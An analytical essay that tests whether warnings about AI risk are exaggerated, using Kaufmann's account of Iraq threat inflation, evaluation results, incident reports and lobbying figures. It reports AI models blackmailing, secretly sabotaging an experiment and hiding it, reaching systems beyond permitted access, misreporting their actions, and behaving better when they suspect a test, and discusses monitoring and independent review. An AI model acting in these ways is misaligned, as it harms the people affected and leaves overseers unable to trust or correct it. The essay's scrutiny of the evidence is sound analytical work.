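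Some retellings come close to Kaufmann's third marker. In a famous story about GPT-4, the model hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. Leaving this out makes the model look far more independent than it was. But most people who repeat the story probably don't know these details, while the Bush administration knew about the dissents it kept secret.

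The critique has limits. Summerfield and his co-authors compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. But if a model plays a blackmailer while it has access to a company's real email, an executive will receive a real threat. They also say explicitly that they want better research because they take the danger seriously.

Anthropic later gave an explanation that fits the comparison with an actor quite well. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes Claude picked up the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer do it. If so, Claude was copying a familiar character rather than working out for itself that survival is useful, which would make the blackmail result weaker evidence for the fourth step of the power-seeking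 argument. The reported change in newer models also suggests developers can train away a bad tendency once they have found it.

Some of the researchers behind the 2025 study ran new experiments a year later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in their 200 runs, although they often interfered and told the team.

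This study meets some of the earlier criticisms, because it reports how often each behaviour occurred and separates secret sabotage from open disobedience. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they looked for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, so the rates don't predict what would happen in normal use. The reassuring results are uncertain too, because a model that never hid its interference in 20 runs might still hide it in as many as 16% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

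The results offer a rough check on whether intent grows with capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. These numbers don't rise steadily, as they should if newer models were steadily more inclined to override people. Twenty runs of one scenario can't establish a trend, and the researchers had tuned the scenario partly on Opus 4.5. Still, the tendency to interfere seems to depend a great deal on how a company trains each model.

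### What models have done on real systems

Real incidents are not open to the objection that a researcher scripted them, but they are harder to interpret because nobody planned them as experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore concludes that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

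That situational explanation is mostly convincing, and Anthropic tested it by editing one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So the misleading instructions don't explain everything, and the model was at least reckless. But Anthropic reports that the models never strayed from the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and made no attempt to hide the evidence. A system quietly gathering power would presumably have done some of these things differently.

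Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This is limited reassurance because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on one Claude model reporting honestly on others. An earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group.

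Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around limits on what it could reach. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the four earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

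In these cases Claude was usually trying to finish a task and treated a restriction as an obstacle. This is instrumental reasoning on a small scale, since the model obtained access because it was useful for the goal, but a careless contractor might do the same. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) takes the carelessness view of a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme. Korman argues that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. He is right that an agent can do serious damage without any ambition. But an agent that ignores limits to finish its work is misaligned by the ordinary definition, and the damage it can do will grow with its abilities even if it becomes no more likely to ignore them.

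OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. This comparison is useful because it provides the sort of baseline that Summerfield and his co-authors find missing elsewhere.

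Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. So in this case a more capable model did behave worse, unlike the later versions of Claude Opus. But the words "lied" and "cheated" are stronger than the two evaluations justify. A model can score badly on reporting its actions because it leaves things out, which may or may not be an attempt to deceive.

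Both sides can apply a double standard to this evidence. An advocate can accept blackmail in an artificial scenario as a sign of what a model really wants, but dismiss good behaviour in an equally artificial scenario as an act. A critic can dismiss the blackmail as role-play, but accept a model's good answers as a sign of good values. Thorstad risked the critic's version of this when he relied on GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours, because he had asked it to imagine being a superintelligence, which is also role-play.

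### When passing a test proves nothing

People who reason circularly about AI often conclude that a model is dangerous if it fails a safety test and is hiding how dangerous it is if it passes. Team B reasoned similarly when it treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine-detection system as a hint that one existed. This reasoning is wrong because passing and failing the same test can't both raise the probability that a model is dangerous.

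Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some hidden misalignment. A misaligned model would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time, perhaps because it can tell that it is in a test. A model without the problem would pass 95% of the time and fail the rest by mistake. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Total | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
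| Before the test | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pass | 90 | 855 | 945 | about 9.5% |
| Fail | 10 | 45 | 55 | about 18.2% |

A pass lowers the estimate from 10% to about 9.5%, and a failure raises it to about 18.2%. The test is weak, so an advocate who says that a pass is barely reassuring would be correct. But the pass is still slightly reassuring, and it has to be if a failure is alarming. The two results, weighted by how often they occur, must average out to the original estimate:

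(0.945 × 9.52%) + (0.055 × 18.18%) = 10%

If one result of a test raises the estimate of hostile intent, the other must lower it, so someone who becomes more worried after either result has not learned anything from the test.

An advocate can consistently treat a pass as a bad sign only if they believe that misaligned models pass more often than good ones. If misaligned models passed 99% of the time because they tried harder to look safe, a pass would raise the estimate to about 10.4%. But a failure would then lower it to about 2.2%, which few people who warn about AI would accept.

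The same rule applies to critics. If they dismiss a failure as showing only that the researchers contrived the scenario, they can't use a pass in that scenario to show that the model is safe.

Repeating a weak test helps if the results are independent. Ten passes in a row would lower the estimate from 10% to about 6.1%. But if a misaligned model that can pass one test can pass them all, the later passes add almost nothing. A better test helps much more. If misaligned models passed only half the time, a single pass would lower the estimate from 10% to about 5.5%, and a failure would raise it to about 53%.

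The dispute should therefore be about how often a misaligned model would pass, which researchers can test. In one version of the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This is a good reason to discount passes by models that can recognise a test. The 2026 study found no such pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of them, compared with 4 of the other 8. The numbers are small, but they are enough to show that the claim that a model passed only because it recognised the test needs evidence for each model.

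*AI 2027* can pass this check if it means that today's tests would probably miss a patient deceiver. Its warning would then have to be open to disproof by a test that such a deceiver could not easily fool, such as a reliable way of reading a model's goals from its internal workings. An advocate who can name no test result that would lower the estimate is making Team B's mistake.

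## Checking whether exaggeration would be corrected in public debate

An exaggerated warning does less harm if someone with good evidence contradicts it and the public listens. The marketplace of ideas failed to correct exaggerated warnings about Iraq, and Kaufmann uses opinion polls to trace that failure. Support for an invasion had fallen to about 50% by August 2002, when the Bush administration began its public campaign, and rose to 66% by March 2003. Support for invading even without allies or the United Nations rose from 20% in June 2002 to 55%. A year after the invasion, although searchers had found no weapons of mass destruction, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed them.

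Kaufmann gives five reasons why public debate didn't correct the Bush administration's exaggerated case for war with Iraq. The administration changed the question, controlled the intelligence and had more authority than its critics. The press, independent experts and the Democrats put up little resistance, and the shock of September 11 had made people less sceptical. He cautions that a single case can't show how common such failures are, but he considers the first four reasons permanent features of American politics. The five reasons may not all apply to AI, because the people giving the warnings don't run the government.

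### Changing the question

Kaufmann's first reason draws on work by the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political scientist William Riker on how a losing side can win by changing what a debate is about. Suppose 40 of 100 voters support a policy and 60 oppose it. The supporters raise a second issue and persuade everyone that it matters more. If 35 of the 40 and 25 of the 60 take their side on the new issue, they win with 60 votes, even though nobody has changed their mind about the policy. The tactic can work even on people who see what is happening, because once they accept that the second issue matters more, they will vote based on it.

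Before 2002, the debate about Iraq was over whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression against neighbouring countries, and most experts thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans directly. By late 2002, between 70% and 90% of Americans told pollsters that he would eventually do so with weapons of mass destruction. Few politicians challenged this belief, because anyone who suggests that a foreign enemy may not be hostile risks looking soft.

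The artist and researcher Salvaggio (2025) describes something similar with AI in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He has attended policy discussions where people talked about laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoided the question of how AI companies might control it. In his account, everyone could support "safety", but corporate power seemed too political. He thinks existential risk persuades lawmakers and journalists because decades of science fiction have prepared them for it. The warnings attract unusually mixed support. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) list the television host Whoopi Goldberg and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the people who praised the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in an anniversary post with the same title.

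Support from across politics is not evidence of manipulation, because a danger that threatened everyone would also win it. A better test is whether the people who changed the subject had evidence for the new one. The Bush administration had no credible new evidence about Hussein's intentions. AI safety advocates had been warning about loss of control for years before the incidents of 2026 gave them some new evidence. A politician can also say fairly easily that an AI model has no wish to take over the world, but would find it much harder to say that China may not be hostile. Kaufmann's first reason therefore fits people who turn AI safety into a race with China better than it fits most safety advocates.

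### Who holds the evidence

Only the White House had access to all the intelligence on Iraq, and it used this advantage in several ways besides keeping dissents secret. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995, told UN inspectors that Iraq had lied to them and that it had destroyed its biological weapons. Officials publicised only the first statement. They also paid for information from exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power, and intelligence officials complained dozens of times about pressure to make their reports fit the official line.

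AI companies have a similar advantage over outsiders. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "massive information asymmetry" between the companies and outside scientists. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks the companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators.

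METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders have been able to check. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models it was using in July, including one it had not released. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. They saw only that document and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

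The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

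In November, METR published two more assessments, for which it had seen much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. From the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

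That reason is plausible, and someone who wants AI to slow down might share it. But the public still gets a verdict with little of the evidence. METR at least had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Americans did not see the dissents on Iraq until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2. METR, which calculated 1.97 from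 one of Anthropic's indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The evidence that METR saw was, on these points, more alarming than what Anthropic had published, whereas the secret evidence about Iraq was less alarming than the public claims. Anthropic also told Congress that the intrusions by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but its own tests later suggested that this was not the whole explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later retreated from the letter and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. A company can therefore warn loudly about future AI while being too reassuring about its current models. However, these examples mostly concern one company and come from people who were looking for problems, so they don't show that whatever else the companies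 are hiding is alarming too.

METR itself may be too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

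Gyges is right about the lack of power. The ties are a reason for caution, but METR has still published findings that embarrass Anthropic. Heavy redaction is not inevitable either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

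### Who speaks with authority

The White House could largely decide what the country argued about in 2002, and its critics had to answer its claims one by one. It could also attack independent experts. In March 2003, Cheney said that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had found no nuclear weapons programme, was wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. According to Kaufmann, the agency's record was better than that of its more alarmist critics. But a December 2002 poll had found that Americans would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52% to 36%.

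Authority also helped officials mislead people without saying anything false. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". He did not say that Hussein had helped them, but many listeners drew that conclusion.

AI safety advocates have no comparable position. The president has dismissed the need for most guardrails, and the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

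Congress was much less divided over Iraq. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and Kaufmann found that none of them questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme. An advocate who exaggerates the danger from AI, by contrast, can expect powerful people to disagree.

But that disagreement may not correct anything. Trump's statement that there will be "more good than bad" from AI contains no evidence about whether a swarm of agents could build a botnet. A president also has far more power than any nonprofit to make people underestimate a danger. The advocates with the most authority are the heads of AI companies, who can say they have seen models that nobody else has. When they talk about those models, they are in a position a little like the White House's, so a listener has reason to ask whether an outside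 evaluator has seen the same thing.

### What the critics can see, and who hears them

Counter-expertise means people with the knowledge, access and standing to contradict a warning in public. In the Iraq debate, the critics with the best access worked for the government and could reach the public only through leaks. The best-known critics of AI warnings can reach the public easily, but most have never seen the companies' unreleased models.

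Yann LeCun has come closest to being a critic with inside knowledge. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, so he knew that company's work from the inside, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, recalls that in 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". The same week, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, called the idea of extinction from AI "colossally dumb". Both men favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and which strict licensing could harm, so they too have a stake in the debate.

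Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, wrote the essay arguing that existential risk probabilities are too unreliable for policy. They also argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, the view that AI Futures Project set out to rebut. Gary Marcus testified to the Senate alongside Altman in 2023 and has a large readership. He rejects predictions of extinction but signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, so he would not suit a journalist looking for someone who opposes all AI regulation.

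Critics can often use public evidence to challenge warnings about AI. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap makes a takeover unlikely for now. He contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which the company first made reliable in a small area with good weather and new roads. Anyone can check his argument against published tests of AI agents. But those tests don't show whether AI companies' unreleased models are equally unreliable, and Skorburg expects the gap to close.

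Many of the people who could check whether the warnings are exaggerated are among those giving them. DW11 (2026) points out in a forum post, *DW11's Shortform*, that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include OpenAI's chief research officer and the chief scientist of Meta, LeCun's former employer. Their signatures make it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance, but don't show what employees who didn't sign believe. LeCun's career suggests that a senior insider can openly doubt the danger, at least at a company that shares his enthusiasm for open models.

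Government analysts are a possible but imperfect substitute for disinterested insiders. Klippenstein, an investigative journalist, considers the US intelligence agencies' account of AI the most reasonable available, though he admits that the agencies are "far from immune to threat inflation". He reads them as saying that AI magnifies existing threats, and notes that their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The Department of Homeland Security's list of AI threats includes disinformation, cybercrime, extremism, and knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, most of which are old problems.

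The evidence for his reading is thin. In two of the three passages he quotes from the Annual Threat Assessment, the agencies discuss control. They call it essential that humans "maintain control of the machines" and warn of the "risk of AI autonomy". The Homeland Security document dates from September 2024, long before AI agents broke into other companies' networks. The agencies also answer to a president who has played down the danger, and after Iraq we shouldn't assume that this has no effect on what they publish.

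Klippenstein's strongest source is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Its researchers examined how AI might cause extinction through engineered pathogens, changes to the climate or nuclear war. Klippenstein reports that they found major physical and practical obstacles to all three. Such an analysis is more useful than an agency's silence because advocates can say which obstacle they think a capable AI would overcome.

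News organisations decide which of these people the public hears. Kaufmann cites FAIR, a media watchdog, which counted 393 sources in stories about Iraq on the ABC, NBC, CBS and PBS evening news over two weeks in early 2003. More than half were US officials. Only 17% were sceptical of the administration's policy, and most of those were Iraqi or other foreign officials. Sceptical Americans made up 4% of all sources, or about 16 people, and only half of them belonged to an expert or advocacy organisation.

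The same method would work for AI. Someone could take two weeks of stories about a warning, list everyone quoted, and record where they work, whether they accept the warning and whether they have seen the evidence behind it. The experts quoted should reflect the range of expert opinion rather than be split equally between the two sides. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed widely about the chance of extinction, so coverage would mislead people if nearly all the experts quoted feared extinction, or if hardly any did.

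Klippenstein complains that the corporate press treats AI as a mass extinction waiting to happen, but he supports this with sensational headlines, which can't show what most coverage is like. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found a different slant in 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates the current alarm by years, but if industry still supplies that many of the sources, both its warnings and its reassurances will get more attention than outsiders' doubts about either.

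### After a shock

September 11 made further attacks seem likely and made Americans less critical of anyone who promised to prevent them. Kaufmann is unsure whether the Iraq war could have happened without the attacks. They made the administration's claims about Iraq easier to believe without being evidence about Iraq, which had no part in them.

The break-ins of summer 2026 were a much smaller shock than September 11. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. They complain that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and add that METR's investigation in August showed the incident was much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. Unlike September 11, these incidents involved the very thing people were warning about, so it was reasonable to become more worried. Public scrutiny also worked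 to some extent, by correcting an account that had been too mild.

A reader should still check which warning an incident supports. The attacks are fairly direct evidence for Amodei's fear of a botnet and much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues make the attacks look like stronger evidence for extinction than they are by repeating a description of the agents as secret "civilizations" and writing that the agents chose leaders and investigated their own mortality.

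Scholars disagree about how a shock affects debate. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, offered competing explanations of the marketplace of ideas' role before the Iraq war. Developing Krebs's view in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argue that the story of a "war on terror" became so dominant that leading Democrats had no argument against invading that the public would have accepted as legitimate. Kaufmann agrees that Democrats feared seeming weak, but he puts more weight on the administration's control of information and the agenda.

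Publishing the forty dissents in 2002 might have changed the outcome if Kaufmann is right, but might have changed little if Krebs and Lobasz are. Many Americans still believed in the weapons a year after the invasion, which is some evidence for Krebs and Lobasz's view, although people also dislike admitting that they supported a war for a bad reason.

No story about AI is too dominant for critics to contradict in public, as Pinker, Marcus and the president all do. Specialist meetings may be different. In the policy discussions that Salvaggio describes, people apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts about superintelligence. Specialists might have had good reason to disagree with Salvaggio himself, since some of his doubts have held up poorly. He attributed many of AI's apparent improvements in 2025 to design tricks, for example. But if people routinely apologise before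 questioning a claim, an exaggeration could last longer among the specialists drafting a policy than in public debate.

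## Finding out who gains from the warnings

Public debate corrects an exaggeration only if somebody has a reason to contradict it. Economists and political scientists have several theories about when that will happen, all of which start with who gains and who loses from a policy.

### Small groups, coalitions and bootleggers

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually beats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a government programme costs 100 million taxpayers $10 each and earns ten companies $80 million each. The country loses $200 million overall. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists and pay for favourable research, while hardly any taxpayer will spend an afternoon finding out whether the programme is worth $10.

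Benjamin Friedman applies this to threats in his chapter for the Cato Institute. If the response to a threat would benefit a few people a lot and cost everyone a little, he expects the government to respond expensively and aggressively. If it would cost a few people a lot and benefit everyone a little, he expects little response, even to a real danger. When both the gains and the costs fall on small groups, the two sides argue and the response is more balanced.

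American military spending is Friedman's main example of a policy with a few large winners. A slowdown in AI is closer to the opposite, because a few companies and their investors would lose enormous sums while everyone would share the benefit of lower risk. By his reasoning, people with money at stake are more likely to understate the danger from AI than to overstate it. Licences for AI developers, however, could help the largest companies and burden small ones, so we should expect a fight over them.

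Small groups can also trade support, as the political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991). In Germany before the First World War, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and large landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Each group backed the other's policy, and Germany ended up with more enemies than either group had wanted. The coalition justified both policies by claiming that hostile powers surrounded the country.

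The economist Bruce Yandle described another kind of coalition in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that made the bootleggers money.

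The details of a law often show whether a bootlegger helped to write it. In the late 1970s, American rules in effect required new coal power stations to install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got cleaner air, but burning low-sulphur coal would often have been a cheaper way to get it. The rules protected mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

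The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI endangers humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he has a financial stake too. His comparison doesn't show whether the Baptists are right, because Sunday drinking could be harmful no matter who sells the alcohol.

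### What each group gains

Nearly every group in the AI debate could gain from exaggeration in either direction.

| Group | What it gains if people overstate the danger from AI | What it gains if people understate it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Products that sound powerful, a reputation for caution, and perhaps rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Faster releases, fewer rules and lower legal and insurance costs |
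| Safety nonprofits and their funders | Donations, attention and influence | Little directly, though funders who own AI shares gain if the companies grow |
| Security agencies and contractors | Larger budgets, especially if the danger comes from a foreign state | Freedom to adopt AI without long safety tests |
| Politicians | Votes from a worried public | Donations from companies that want light rules, and credit for economic growth |
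| News media | A larger audience | Good relations with the companies that supply their stories |
| Investors and firms that would pay for regulation | Little, unless the rules hurt their competitors more | Higher profits and share prices |

Friedman observes that arms manufacturers mostly leave talk of danger to officers, politicians and experts, because the manufacturers are too obviously biased to be convincing. AI companies issue much of the warning about AI themselves, which at least makes their interest easier to see than that of a think tank that takes donations from a defense contractor.

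He also argues that security agencies exaggerate most when a threat fits the work they already do. A rival state fits the armed forces' work much better than a misaligned model does, so they have more reason to exaggerate the danger from China than the danger of losing control of AI.

### Where the money goes

Most political money from the AI industry goes to lobbying or to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The lobbying figures below come from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The election figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic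 splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports Anthropic's gifts, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports the research grant.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million together, 61% more than a year earlier |
| Federal lobbying by Meta, July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
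| Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | Google about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million, OpenAI $2.22 million |
| Spending by all AI super PACs on the 2026 congressional elections | $79 million across 68 seats |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards | $40 million |
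| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident | $36 million |

Anthropic's gifts support regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the largest network, Leading the Future, does oppose strict rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Brockman is funding this campaign for lighter rules while OpenAI's chief executive calls for safety requirements.

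The two sides spent the most against each other in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First, the network linked to Public First Action, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so we can't infer much from the result about whether voters believed the warnings.

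According to Sledge, Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. That limits Anthropic's direct role, although a restricted gift can free other money for campaigns. Politicians may now have more to gain from warning about AI than from accepting the industry's donations. In November's elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

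Safety nonprofits have mixed financial interests. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of their main funders and also owns AI investments. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would receive some of the proceeds. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan estimates the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock market listings. A safety group's warnings may attract donations, but if they led to a long halt in AI development, the shares behind many future donations would lose much of their value.

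### The charge that companies warn for profit

Critics suspect AI companies of three motives: making their products sound powerful, distracting people from present harms, and winning rules that hurt competitors.

Andrew Ng listed several such incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch. He wrote that some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger to interest investors, because a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He also accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models. He said others warn about AI to present themselves as the safe alternative or to sell help with complying with new rules.

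The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has drawn on old stories about intelligent machines and spent years presenting its leaders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists asked too little about why anyone should trust the claims that Coxon and Hubinger made in September. Ball suspects that the companies now believe their own myth, so his argument does not require anyone to be lying.

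Ball's own examples weaken his claim that the industry imposed the story. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares work at a nonprofit. The industry did not invent the story, though it may have made it more famous.

In the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from current dangers, such as military systems that already use AI to kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

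Alexander (2026) calls all of these explanations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He begins with people who do not work for the companies. In a 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both warn of catastrophe. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity.

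Alexander then shows that some company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence in a long exchange with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

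Altman's record is similar. In February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products. Alexander is less convincing when he dismisses every version of the charge. Yandle's theory still applies if the Baptists are sincere, and one person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Amodei may have feared an arms race since 2017 and still prefer a law that suits Anthropic. Alexander also says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak more freely.

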